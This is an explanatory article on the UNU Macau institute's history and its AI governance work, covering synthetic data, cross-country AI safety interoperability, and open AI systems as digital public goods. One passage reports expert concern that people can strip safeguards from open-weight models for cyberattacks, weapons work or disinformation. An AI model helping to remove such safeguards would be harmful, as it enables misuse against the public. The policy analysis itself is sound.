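# The United Nations University Institute in Macau and its work on AI governance

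## From software training to AI for development, 1992 to 2024

The United Nations University Institute in Macau (UNU Macau) is a United Nations research and training institute for digital technology and sustainable development. It is based in Macau, a former Portuguese territory on China's south coast, and is part of the United Nations University (UNU), which has 13 institutes in 12 countries and its headquarters in Tokyo. UNU describes itself in its *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025) as a decentralised system of policy-oriented think tanks, though its institutes also teach. Each institute takes its mandate from its own statute and an agreement with its host country, according to the United Nations (2025). Jingbo Huang, who holds a doctorate in education from Columbia University, directs UNU Macau. Serge Stinckwich, a computer scientist who models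 complex systems, heads its research.

The institute ties its work to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030, including ending poverty and acting on climate change. It focuses on the Global South, the UN's loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. From 2024 its publications also refer frequently to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI that member states adopted that September at the Summit of the Future in New York. The compact commits them to shared principles for using these technologies responsibly and for everyone's benefit.

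### From formal methods to digital development

The institute began as a school for software specialists. UNU ran two studies in the late 1980s on what developing countries needed in computing, and its governing council then set up the International Institute for Software Technology (UNU-IIST), which opened in Macau in July 1992. *Beijing takes the software pearl in Macau's crown* (Bowen, 1999), by a computer scientist who spent the summer of 1999 there, described a small group of specialists in formal methods. These are mathematical techniques for specifying and designing software with fewer errors. Lecturers and engineers from developing countries came on fellowships, took a few short, intensive courses, and then studied one topic in depth with a tutor. Staff also taught abroad, in Africa, Asia, the former Soviet Union and Eastern and Central Europe. Where a country had no undergraduate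 degree in computer science, they could help design one.

China, Portugal and the Macau government paid for all this, Bowen reported. UNU Macau credits the same three on its history page but gives no sums. The early plans relied on an endowment from China, Portugal and organisations in Portugal and Macau. The Macau authorities supplied the building, a 1905 villa that had belonged to the writer Manuel da Silva Mendes. Apart from the central office in Tokyo, nine UNU entities have endowments, the smallest worth 5 million dollars. Institutes without a significant endowment depend mainly on fundraising, which UNU warns leaves them exposed when donors' preferences change.

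In 2014 the institute's specialists in electronic government moved to Guimarães, Portugal, where they became a separate UNU unit. The following year UNU rebuilt the institute as the Institute on Computing and Society (UNU-CS), under Michael Best of Georgia Tech. Best wanted social scientists to work with the computer scientists, and planned laboratories for peacebuilding, women's empowerment and locally gathered data. The institute later took its present name, UNU Macau, but its *Digital Technologies for Sustainable Development* still gives the 1992 name as the formal one. The institute now lists its research areas as responsible AI, gender and technology, digital health and wellbeing, and participatory modelling.

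The institute has served the same countries throughout. It first taught their engineers to write correct programs, and now mostly advises their governments on how software affects people. Another UNU institute may soon share this work. According to United Nations University's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), UNU confirmed in October 2025 that it would open a separate Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Bologna in 2026 as its dedicated research centre for responsible AI governance.

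### The ChatGPT essay

In September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fan wrote up a talk by Stinckwich for the institute's blog in *On the Unsustainability of ChatGPT*. Stinckwich called the chatbot "a wonderful tool but also probably an unsustainable tool". Fan briefly lists the main uses of language models (writing, translation, summaries and computer code) and then turns to the risks. In their announcement of the talk, United Nations University's *UNU Generative AI series*, the organisers had written that AI in general could help with poverty, pandemics and climate change, but that language models brought new challenges and threats to the goals.

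The first of the risks is disinformation. A language model predicts probable words, and probable words can be false. Fan reports a dispute over whether this can be fixed. People in the industry promised a solution within two years, while the linguist Emily Bender argued that a system built on autocompletion has no mechanism for making its output factual. The essay does not separate errors, such as a model inventing a reference, from deception, such as a person using a model to spread lies on a large scale during an election. The two are likely to need different remedies.

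The second risk is environmental. Fan estimates that training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, emitted 500 tons of carbon dioxide, equivalent to 600 flights between London and New York, and that training BLOOM, an open model from the company Hugging Face, emitted 25 tons, or 30 flights. That is about 0.8 tons a flight, which is one passenger's share, so the 600 flights represent 600 passengers, enough to fill perhaps two large airliners. The figures also exclude emissions from running the models after release. Fan notes that BLOOM's emissions were lower partly because it ran on nuclear electricity, which suggests that the power source matters as well as the model's size. Fan's argument that ChatGPT is also commercially unsustainable is weaker, because it cites a running cost of 700,000 dollars a day without comparing it with revenue.

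Fan's third complaint is that OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's full workings, where its data came from or how the company had selected the data. As an example, the essay cites TIME's finding that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya, for workers there to label toxic material. Each worker read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Some reported mental health problems, and Sama ended the contract eight months early.

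Fan does not link any of these harms to a particular goal, though Goal 13 on climate action and Goal 8 on decent work are obvious candidates. The closing passage is more about safety than the rest. Fan writes that AI is becoming an empirical science, in which people build complex systems first, then try to work out the consequences and how to use them safely.

### Synthetic data for countries with few records

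Stinckwich also worked on a narrower problem, the shortage of records for training AI models in many developing countries. The brief *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023) examined one proposed remedy, synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates to stand in for records of real people or events. Tshilidzi Marwala is the rector of UNU, and Eleonore Fournier-Tombs works at its policy research centre in New York. An international committee then expanded the brief into a guideline with 13 recommendations, *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (De Wilde, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The guideline is a UNU-wide document, although Stinckwich was an author and Huang supported the committee's work.

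The oldest synthetic data generators use statistical methods to fill gaps in a table with plausible values, or to add noise to real records so that nobody can trace them. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed going further and generating records by statistical analysis, to protect the confidentiality of the people in a dataset. Most developers now prefer deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn patterns from examples and produce new, similar ones. Their output tends to be more realistic, but developers find it harder to control how often each kind of case appears. A dataset may be fully synthetic, replace only the sensitive parts of real records, or mix real and generated records.

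Text from a chatbot counts as synthetic data too. This is a problem for the Global South, because whatever was scarce in the training data will be scarce in the output. Marwala and colleagues give the example of TshiVenda, a language of southern Africa, in which language models are less accurate than they are in English. A country with few digital texts therefore cannot fix the shortage just by generating more with a chatbot.

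The case for synthetic data starts from the cost and scarcity of real data. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists collection costs, missing real-world data and legal limits among the obstacles to building AI systems. De Wilde and colleagues add that synthetic data could let a health ministry train a model without handling patients' files, or a poor government test disaster plans in simulation. They also say it could correct datasets that leave people out. Marwala and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers. A model trained on data from 20 men and 12 women is right for 97 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women. Adding synthetic records of 8 women raises accuracy for women to 85 per cent. It stays below 97 per cent because generated records may never quite match the quality of real ones. Some practical support for the general idea comes from SDGClassy, a UN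 program that sorts texts by Sustainable Development Goal. It had few properly labelled examples to learn from, and adding examples written by ChatGPT improved it.

Suppose a health ministry wants a model that identifies which patients with fever need hospital care. It has 1,000 records from the capital and 40 from a clinic in a remote district, where different diseases are common. The district supplies under 4 per cent of the records, so a model trained on them would mostly learn patterns from the capital. The ministry fits a generator to the 40 district records, uses it to produce 960 synthetic ones, and trains the model on equal numbers from both places. If the generator has captured how symptoms and outcomes are related in the district, the model should make fewer mistakes there.

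Now suppose that one patient in ten in the district is pregnant, but pregnant women rarely manage the journey to the clinic, so only one of the 40 records is for a pregnant patient. The generator reproduces the clinic's rate, so about 24 of the 960 new patients will be pregnant, where a fair sample of the district would have 96. This is how bias passes from real data into synthetic data. All 24 are also variations on the same woman, so the file's 25 pregnant patients provide evidence about only one real person.

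Her privacy is also at risk. A generator that "overfits" stays too close to its source, so some of the 24 may share her age, village and diagnosis. De Wilde and colleagues write that synthetic data contain no personally identifiable information, but a little later they call re-identification a real risk. The clinic case supports the second statement. It is also a reason to doubt, at least for datasets this small, their advice that synthetic data should preferably be open to everyone.

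Repeating the process can also remove pregnant patients from the data entirely. Suppose the ministry deletes the original records to protect its patients, keeps 40 generated records, and fits next year's generator to those. If the current generator draws each record independently at the old rate, the chance that none of the 40 describes a pregnant patient is (39/40)^40, or about 36 per cent. A generator fitted only to such a batch cannot produce records of pregnant patients. Keeping the 40 real records in every year's training data prevents this loss, but it does not fix the problem of the missing women.

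Marwala and colleagues thought this sort of feedback could affect the internet as a whole. They cited *The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on how models forget when they learn from generated data, and warned that generative models might collapse as synthetic material filled the web. De Wilde and colleagues kept the passage about the web but left out the collapse, writing only that it would become harder to separate real data from synthetic data and to trace where a bias came from. The concern persists in *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on AI agents, which describes errors compounding from one model to the next with nobody there to notice. The commentary makes this argument without measurements, and neither UNU document has its own measurements of how much generated data a model can absorb before it gets worse.

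For the clinic, the ministry would follow the seven technical recommendations roughly like this. It describes the 40 records and any bias it cannot remove. It brings in social scientists and local people, who might well point out that pregnant women are missing from the records when a statistician would not. It tries several ways of generating data, writes down the methods and settings, and publishes measures of quality. It watermarks the generated records so that people and machines can recognise them, perhaps with an extra column if the data is in a table, and protects them against tampering. Then it tests the finished model on real patients. This is the most valuable step and, for a small clinic, the hardest, because if the ministry sets aside 10 of its 40 real records, a single wrong answer moves the score by ten percentage points.

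The six policy recommendations are much vaguer. De Wilde and colleagues want global standards for quality and security, local enforcement, ethical guidelines, research networks, and a fair balance between the people who generate, curate and use the data. They do not say who should write the standards or what a dataset must achieve to pass. The thirteenth recommendation is for policies to make sure that synthetic data narrow the gap between North and South, which restates the overall aim. Two more definite proposals from the earlier brief are not among the 13. The brief proposed a working group on synthetic data within the UN's efforts on AI, and it advised developers to use real data where they could.

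The second omission seems a pity because the committee itself added the risk that officials could generate data about a marginalised group without ever consulting it. To the ministry, 960 synthetic patients may look like a cheap alternative to sending a nurse to the district. De Wilde and colleagues call this a danger to democratic participation and self-determination, and add that where rights are weak, governments or others could use such tools against groups they have long persecuted.

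### The "AI for All" conference

UNU launched the guideline on 25 April 2024 at "AI for All: Bridging Divides, Building a Sustainable Future", its first AI conference in Macau. The proceedings, *UNU Macau AI Conference 2024* (Hidalgo-Sanchis, Meng and Nyamawe, 2024), record 398 participants, but UNU's news page reported nearly 500, and Huang told a local reporter a similar number (Pastorin, 2024, *UNU hosts its first AI conference in Macau*). The proceedings also list 36 senior government technology officials from 16 countries of the Global South, including Bangladesh and Vanuatu. The sponsors included Huawei, Tencent, the casino company MGM, the Chinese education company Chunlai, and the Austrian foreign ministry.

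Access, skills, data and representation recur throughout the conference papers. Marwala's preface begins with the SDGs, where over a third of the targets had stalled or slipped back since 2015, and with the 2.6 billion people who had no internet connection. One of the three conference tracks was on skills, and the institute was offering policymakers courses with titles such as "Demystifying AI". The session on synthetic data dealt with missing records. On representation, Huang wanted to bring together the Global North and South and "the cultural East and West", and a Cambodian official thanked the institute for scholarships that let young people from the Global South attend.

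The UNU Global AI Network also launched at the conference. It is meant to spread knowledge about AI among universities, companies, governments and civil society groups. UNU counted more than 30 members at the ceremony, including Cambodia's telecommunications ministry, an institute at Tsinghua University, the African Society in Digital Sciences, and the Chinese AI companies Tencent and SenseTime. Huang told Pastorin that over 50 members from 19 countries had signed up. Hidalgo-Sanchis and colleagues report that the network had secured seed funding for a first project, but they don't say how much or from whom.

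Huang hoped to take the results to New York that September. UNU Macau drew a set of policy directions from the discussions, and in July *The UNU Macau AI Conference 2024* (Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2024) presented them as a UNU contribution to the Summit of the Future. According to the proceedings, speakers in one session advised developing countries to write national AI strategies, pick a few sectors for early adoption and spend on education. Farzad Sabetzadeh, of the City University of Macau, argued for adapting existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, and for counting AI in carbon accounts, which answers part of the complaint in the ChatGPT essay. Another speaker, drawing on research in the palm oil and coffee sectors of Southeast Asia, thought smallholder farmers would need governance mechanisms to benefit much from AI.

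United Nations University's *One UN on AI* promoted the meeting with the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and Huang told Pastorin that she wanted to "strike a balance between development and safety for AI". De Wilde and colleagues are more specific about safety in the guideline. They treat it partly as accuracy, since a model trained on data from too few people like its users will make dangerous mistakes about them. They also worry about leaks, tampering and disinformation, which they say had begun to affect elections, peacekeeping and local conflicts. Neither the guideline nor the ChatGPT essay discusses whether people might lose control of an AI system. UNU Macau took up safety rules as a separate subject in a 2025 report.

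## Making AI safety rules compatible across countries, 2025

*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom on self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data. In AI governance, interoperability means that different countries' principles, laws and technical standards can work together without being identical. Yik Chan Chin of Beijing Normal University led the project with Huang and Stinckwich. The report is dated 15 October 2025, and the authors posted it as a preprint in January 2026.

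The project came out of the UNU Global AI Network. Chin joined the network after attending the Macau conference where it launched, according to United Nations University's *Advancing Safe, Interoperable, and Human-Centered AI Governance*. The four country teams worked online. All seven main authors are network members, and the Chinese AI company SenseTime sponsored the study, according to United Nations University's *New Policy Report on Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*.

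### What counts as safety, and as compatible

Chin and colleagues define AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, mitigation, and management of potential harms" from AI systems. The harms can be deliberate or accidental, can be physical, psychological or economic, and can affect one person or the whole world. This definition is broad enough to cover both a biased exam grader and an engineered pandemic. The common risks they list are narrower: algorithmic bias, leaks of private data, misinformation and deepfakes, and unreliable decisions. AI systems already cause all of these problems. The paper mentions loss of human control and AI-assisted weapons only later, among the gaps in current rules.

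The four countries also define "safety" differently. The China study includes national security and social stability, and switches between "safety" and "security", which are the same word in Chinese. The South Korean study includes alignment with human values. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The four governments could therefore sign the same AI safety pledge but understand it to impose different duties.

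Ethical interoperability is meant to solve this sort of problem. Chin and colleagues use the term for the ability of institutions to cooperate across different moral frameworks. They suggest collecting each country's stated principles, working out what each country means by them, and sorting the results into compatible, partly compatible and incompatible. The joint chapters don't do this for the four countries. This omission matters because "privacy" and "fairness" appear in nearly everyone's principles, and disagreements would show up only when comparing what each country means by them.

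Legal interoperability lies between fragmented laws and a single law. Countries can align their laws with an outside benchmark, such as the EU's data protection regulation, or agree on one text. They can also keep their own laws and accept another country's as good enough, as Britain does when it lets personal data flow to South Korea. Their regulators can also work together on cases and research. Chin and colleagues do not want complete uniformity because it takes away national flexibility and because competition between rules can show which ones work best.

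Technical interoperability means systems can exchange information and use what they receive. Shared standards are the usual way to achieve this. For example, China's functional safety standard for road vehicles is equivalent to the international one, ISO 26262. Chin and colleagues think technical interoperability matters less for the most advanced AI models, because different companies' models rarely need to connect to one another. They would prioritize common security standards over common data formats.

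### How the four countries were compared

A local team wrote each country study. David Raho of Sheffield Hallam University covered the UK, Hag-Min Kim's group at Kyung Hee University covered South Korea, and James Ong of the Artificial Intelligence International Institute covered Singapore. Chunli Bi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led the China study. The joint chapters compare the countries on seven points: objectives, regulators, ethical principles, binding measures, targeted frameworks, technical standards and main risks. The methods chapter also lists seven points, but replaces the last three with governance approach, level of international integration and institutional components.

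A comparison like this can show which rules exist, who enforces them and which outside benchmarks they follow. It shows much closer alignment on self-driving vehicles and data than on education. China, South Korea and the UK take part in the UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, and Singapore follows a UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. The EU's data protection regulation serves as a model well beyond Europe. In education, the countries have aligned little beyond child data protection and joint research.

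It is much less useful for showing whether any of this prevents harm. Chin and colleagues call an instrument "effective" if most of the four countries have adopted it or if it complements another instrument, so even a useless standard would qualify if three of the governments had adopted it.

The South Korean study describes problems that a table of laws would not have shown. The country had a privacy law, ethical principles for AI in education and a review system for digital textbooks when it began piloting AI textbooks in March 2025. About 30 per cent of schools used them in the first semester, but 98.5 per cent of teachers in a national survey said they had not been trained well enough to use such tools. In August the National Assembly downgraded the textbooks from official to supplementary material.

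Readers cannot use the country studies to rank the four governments, because the studies used different methods of assessment and different evidence. Kim's group scored South Korea from 1 to 5, Raho rated the UK in words from "weak" to "strong", and Bi's team wrote short descriptions without grades. Raho and Bi's team worked from documents, while Kim's group also interviewed experts and summarised the answers of six anonymous respondents.

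Some of the agreement between the countries is also weaker than it appears. Chin and colleagues count all four as participants in the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China has endorsed the G20's AI principles, which draw on the OECD's, but has not adhered to the OECD principles themselves. China is also not among the signatories that Chin and colleagues list for the 2024 Seoul Declaration, in which the other three countries committed to compatible AI governance.

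The choice of countries limits the findings further. All four have capable regulators and large technology sectors or easy access to them. None is in Africa or Latin America, and none is poor. The study can help a government that already has vehicle inspectors and a data protection office, but it contains little evidence about one that has neither.

### Who pays when a self-driving car crashes

Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a cyclist and hits her while the person behind the wheel is reading. The cyclist did nothing wrong, and the fault lies in a software update written abroad. Who pays her hospital bills?

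In China, according to Chin and colleagues, the vehicle's operator is presumed liable unless someone proves that human error or force majeure caused the crash. This is hard to follow, because it seems to let a careless operator escape liability by proving carelessness. The Road Traffic Safety Law has no special rule for automated driving. Under its ordinary rule, compulsory insurance pays first, and if the cyclist was not at fault, the motor vehicle's side owes the rest. Shenzhen's 2022 local regulations go further, making the driver liable, or the owner or manager if the car has no driver, and allowing a claim against the manufacturer afterwards if the car was defective. The report is inconsistent about how settled the rules are. Liability is described as "clear" in one table of the China study, but unclear responsibility is listed among the risks in another. According to a table in the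 joint appendix, China has yet to introduce rules for deciding liability in such crashes.

The cyclist has a simpler path to compensation in South Korea. Under a 2020 amendment to the country's accident compensation law, the person who operates the car as its owner, or as someone entitled to use it, is liable first, even when the car is driving itself. That person can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or software supplier if a defect contributed.

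In Singapore she would have to show under ordinary negligence law that somebody was careless, which is difficult when the mistake came from software that nobody can easily explain. Singapore helps her by requiring a "black box" data recorder in the car and either third-party insurance or a deposit of at least 1.5 million Singapore dollars.

Chin and colleagues are least accurate on the UK. They write that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts liability to the system operator or manufacturer and recognises the AI system as the accountable entity. But the cyclist's compensation comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove negligence. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

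The 2024 Act mainly addresses a different question, which is who answers to the state for how the car drives. It protects the person behind the wheel from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. It instead makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for keeping the car safe and legal, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The company can also commit a crime by hiding or falsifying safety information. The Act does not make the AI system a legal person. When the report came out, the government did not expect the full scheme to start before the second half of 2027.

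Chin and colleagues also write that none of the four countries has specific liability rules for "Level 5" vehicles, which could drive anywhere without human help. This is misleading for Britain, whose laws do not depend on these levels. The 2024 Act provides for journeys with nobody in the driving seat, which a licensed operator must oversee.

The cyclist would probably be compensated in all four countries, but who pays and what the cyclist must prove would differ. Chin and colleagues want more uniform liability rules and look partly to WP.29 for them, but that forum writes technical regulations for vehicles and leaves compensation to national law. A common format for crash data might be easier to agree on. China, South Korea and Singapore already require data recorders, and Britain has a specification for collecting data on incidents in trials. All four systems need information on whether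 the car or the human was driving and which version of the software was running.

### The barriers

Much of the compatibility that Chin and colleagues found depends on who writes the rules. Apart from a few UN texts, such as the vehicle regulations and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the four countries take most of their benchmarks from the EU, the OECD, the G7 and similar groups based in the Global North. Countries with little economic or technical weight have to accept standards they did not shape. At least twelve international bodies are also working on AI standards. Their projects overlap and their vocabulary is inconsistent, which is hardest for small companies to deal with.

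Another barrier is that ethical principles are mostly voluntary, so they tend to be set aside when they conflict with commercial or political interests. Chin and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, under which companies obtain a certificate to move personal data between member countries. The certificate does not guarantee that a company follows the law of the country receiving the data. In an example of firmer enforcement, South Korea's privacy regulator has ordered the deletion of an AI model trained on improperly exported data.

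Chin and colleagues write that states hinder cooperation on AI safety by competing for technological leadership and tending to treat data as a security matter. They say this affects research on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) the most.

Chin and colleagues also found two gaps in current rules. First, national programmes such as Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit for checking a system against 11 principles, test finished applications but do little about the general-purpose models underneath. A school chatbot might pass its checks while running on a model whose training data nobody has examined. Second, governance standards concentrate on fairness and privacy and neglect severe but less likely dangers, such as loss of control, bioweapons and advanced cyberattacks. Chin and colleagues call this neglect a blind spot.

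Two of the six respondents in the South Korean interviews raised a more basic objection: they thought that safety and interoperability conflict. One cited government agencies that strip names from their records to protect people and then cannot match those records with another agency's. The joint chapters mostly assume that greater compatibility reduces risk. It can do so by spreading good rules or by stopping a company from seeking out the weakest regulator. But countries can also agree on a low standard, and a system that connects easily to others gives an attacker more ways in.

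### The 20 recommendations

Three of the recommendations are ethical, twelve regulatory and five technical. The regulatory ones cover institutions, public participation, benchmarks, data and liability law, and research and education. The technical ones include creating dedicated standards for AI in schools and reducing duplication between standards bodies. A timetable lists 14 items, all marked high priority, so it will not help a ministry with a small budget decide where to begin.

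The most fully described proposal is ethical self-certification. The UN would design a report form, which governments, regional bodies and organisations would fill in and update every year. The form would cover transparency, accountability, social and environmental effects, public engagement, fairness and outside auditing. A school system thinking of buying a foreign tutoring program could then compare the developer's answers with its own principles, without first settling whose definition of fairness is right.

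Whether this worked would depend on the questions. Everybody will answer yes to "Is your system fair?", so it would be much more useful to ask "For which groups of pupils did you measure the error rate, and what was it?" Chin and colleagues give the headings but not the measures, and they do not say what would happen to a government or company that filed a false report. They could have made the outside audit compulsory, since they named voluntary principles as a barrier.

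Chin and colleagues also propose a global benchmark for AI safety and security, with a target date of 2025 to 2026. They mean a common reference for national rules, not a test of AI models. The UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance could draw it up, with enough countries taking part to correct the North's dominance. Chin and colleagues do not say what the benchmark should contain. Their closest suggestion is a separate recommendation that governments publish yearly figures on self-driving accidents, data breaches and public trust. These figures would measure outcomes, but an accident count means little without the number of miles driven.

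The most ambitious idea is a multilateral system, with its own institution or mechanism, to coordinate the safe trade and use of data and AI. States would negotiate it on the basis of sovereign equality, the UN Charter principle that all member states have the same legal standing. The report does not specify the system's powers, budget or membership, or include it in the timetable. Earlier in the report, Chin and colleagues warn that working through a global agency usually produces a large bureaucracy, but they do not explain how this system would avoid that.

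Two recommendations address the blind spot on severe risks. The first is to spend much more internationally on safety and alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. This would include testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and a network of national AI safety institutes could lead the work. The second is for governments to plan for catastrophic scenarios and directly oversee general-purpose models, including their training data. Chin and colleagues also want binding, auditable duties to test high-risk AI before and after release, report incidents and take corrective action.

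These passages would require the most from AI companies, and they come largely from two of the country studies. Raho had urged Britain to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and to plan for catastrophes. Kim's group had called for binding duties in place of soft ethical guidance. The joint chapters took a much milder idea from the China study, insurance against liability for data sent abroad. The report does not specify who must do the testing or at what point a result should stop a release.

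### SenseTime's money and the China study

SenseTime has a commercial interest in the subject, as the study covers two of its markets. The company is best known for facial recognition but has also sold self-driving software and AI teaching materials. In 2019 the US government restricted American exports to SenseTime, saying its technology had been used to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime has rejected such accusations.

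The report's acknowledgements thank SenseTime for "generous funding" and six people for comments. They do not specify the amount, or whether SenseTime helped choose the topic, read drafts or could ask for changes. United Nations University named the sponsor in its announcement of the report, but not in its blog post about Chin's work.

In the China study, government researchers assessed the government's own rules. Bi's team works for an academy that belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the three main regulators of self-driving vehicles in the study. The other named teams came from two universities and an independent institute.

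Bi's team wrote that rural regulators lack expertise, voluntary ethical guidelines are weakly enforced, cities handle self-driving accidents differently, and conflicting definitions of "important data" make companies comply twice. Most of these are problems of administration or trade. Kim's group was tougher on its own government, giving South Korea 2 out of 5 for the legal enforceability of its rules on AI in education. Raho praised Britain a good deal but called the 2020 exam-grading algorithm a fiasco. The joint chapters' overview of Singapore has no criticism, although a later table lists the lack of a clear liability rule for fully autonomous cars.

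Bi's team warn about foreign governments gaining access to Chinese data, and Raho warns that British data could end up feeding an authoritarian state's surveillance. The joint chapters repeat only the Chinese warning. Whatever the reason, the omission is unfortunate because a facial recognition company sponsored the study.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that SenseTime steered the conclusions. Raho's warning remains in the published UK study. Binding tests and government oversight of training data would be costly for a company that builds large models. The stress on sovereign equality suits Beijing, but the principle is also in the UN Charter, and an institute that works for the Global South could be expected to complain about the North's dominance. The choice of authors probably shaped the China study more than the money did.

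Careless editing may explain some of the other problems. The China study places Gangnam, a district of Seoul, in Shenzhen, and lists a South Korean plan for school technology as Chinese. One joint table gives China 34 pilot zones for self-driving vehicles, but that is South Korea's figure, and the China study lists 17. The UK material presents a data protection bill as current policy, though the bill lapsed in 2024 and Parliament passed a different law in 2025. The teams would probably have caught most of these mistakes by checking each other's chapters, which would also have given the China study a reader from outside the Chinese government.

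## Open AI systems, AI agents and young people, 2025 to 2026

In the summer of 2026 UNU Macau published two reports on AI systems that governments might adopt. The first was about digital public goods, which are openly licensed software, data, content or AI systems that meet set standards of safety and public benefit. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, started in 2019 by Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT, sets the standards and keeps a register of products that meet them. Its nine requirements include an open licence, clear ownership, privacy protection and relevance to the SDGs. A typical product is DHIS2, a health information system that health ministries use in more than 70 countries.

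In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why none of the 241 products on the register at the start of 2026 was an AI system. The Asian Development Bank commissioned and paid for the study. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET) was a partner and announced the release in New York on 25 June (UN ODET, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report*, 2026). By then Stinckwich had moved to UNU's Paris office, and Jaimee Stuart, a psychologist and co-author, had become acting head of research in Macau.

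### How the assessment worked

The project began with a workshop of 25 people at UN headquarters in June 2025. The team then reviewed the literature and interviewed 21 specialists for 30 to 60 minutes each, online or at conferences in Geneva and Singapore. In January and February 2026 it surveyed 37 people recruited by email and on LinkedIn. The participants came from UN agencies, governments, companies, universities and civil society, in developed and developing countries.

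ADB, which helped fund the study, belongs to the alliance and plans to submit its own software for certification, so it has an interest in the entry rules. It suggested people to interview, two of the interviewees worked for it, and its staff commented on drafts. Stinckwich and colleagues disclose all this, while Chin's team disclosed less about SenseTime.

The survey asked people to rate ten attributes of an AI digital public good from 1 to 5. Free access without interference from third parties had the highest average rating, 4.70, and being free of charge had the lowest, 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI rated being free of charge at 4.46 on average, compared with 3.79 among those from better-prepared countries. Stinckwich and colleagues call this difference significant. The averages imply groups of 13 and 24 people, and a standard test gives about a 4 per cent probability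 of so large a gap by chance, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold. Across ten attributes, however, the probability of at least one such gap by chance is about one in three.

People who rated "open source" highly tended to rate public benefit and the SDGs lower. Stinckwich and colleagues take this as a sign that maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial results. I think they read too much into a correlation among 37 sets of opinions, since nobody measured what any open system had done.

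Twenty interviewees answered a question about whether AI needs its own definition of a digital public good. Nine said yes, four said no and seven preferred to extend the existing definition. Most of the software developers wanted a separate definition, because an AI system's behaviour depends on much more than its code.

### Why an open licence is not enough

Anyone who has the source code of ordinary software can work out what it does and change it. An AI model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training produces from data. A company can release the weights and keep the training data secret, or publish everything but restrict what people may do with it. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore treat openness as a matter of degree. They recommend describing it with the Model Openness Framework, which lists 17 components of a model, such as weights, training code and test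 data, and sorts models into three classes by how many components the developer has released under open licences.

Even a completely open model may be of little use to a poor country. Suppose a health ministry in Cambodia downloads one to answer patients' questions. It pays no licence fee but still needs computers to run the model, engineers to adapt it, medical text in Khmer, and people who can check the answers. One government interviewee said that AI without Khmer would be useless to Cambodians. The answers need checking because a model that works well in English may give bad advice in Khmer.

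If the advice harms a patient, it may be unclear who should put things right. The developer may not know that the ministry is using the model, the ministry may not understand how it works, and the patient may have nowhere to complain. A certificate from the original release would be of little help, because the ministry's engineers have since changed the model. Somebody also has to pay for maintenance. Several interviewees worried about free riders, who use a shared system without contributing to it.

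Openness also makes misuse easier. Interviewees pointed out that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and use it for cyberattacks, weapons development or disinformation. One suggested releasing a system in stages, starting with the research paper and ending with the weights once its safety is better understood. The order matters because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied. Yet the ten headline recommendations do not include testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

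The argument that an open licence is insufficient is convincing, but it is based on reasoning, earlier literature and expert opinion. Stinckwich and colleagues did not track an open AI system in use to measure who benefited.

Their recommendations come under four headings:

- **Standards:** use the Model Openness Framework, create a route for systems trained on sensitive data, require evidence that a system suits public services, and add a short set of measures of public value and risk.
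- **Accountability:** coordinate support around the alliance, and publish a map of who is responsible for data, updates, incidents and complaints.
- **Finance:** give developers in poorer countries access to shared computing, and tie funding and renewal to regular reports on results.
- **Equity:** pay for training data in local languages, and build up local capacity to evaluate and audit AI.

Linking funding to results is probably the most useful of these, because it would produce the evidence the study lacks. The measures would need to be few and cheap to collect because, as Stinckwich and colleagues acknowledge, heavy reporting duties favour large organisations over the small teams the register is supposed to help.

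### The dispute over training data

The alliance disagreed with part of this before the official launch. Writing on behalf of its secretariat, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) stated in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that a system either is or is not a digital public good. The alliance also uses the Model Openness Framework but requires the most demanding class, which includes open training data. Gimpel and Mirón Torres added that the alliance's documentation rules already cover much of the evidence requested in the study.

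The practical difference is clearest for a model trained on hospital records. Stinckwich and colleagues would let a trusted institution hold the records and give access under set conditions, with rules on who benefits and who answers for misuse. The alliance would currently leave the model off the register. It argues that outsiders need the data to check a system properly for harm or to rebuild it independently of its developer, and that exceptions would gradually weaken the label. Gimpel and Mirón Torres accept that some useful systems will fail to qualify as a result.

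The alliance's position is hard for developers of medical models to satisfy. Those who need identifiable patient records cannot qualify, because publishing the records would break the alliance's own privacy requirement. An earlier expert group had suggested releasing samples or synthetic data when the real data must stay private, but synthetic records can carry over the gaps and privacy risks of the originals. A separate category for systems with controlled data might be a reasonable compromise, since governments could then find these systems without mistaking them for fully open ones. The alliance is reviewing its open data rule, a year after the last update.

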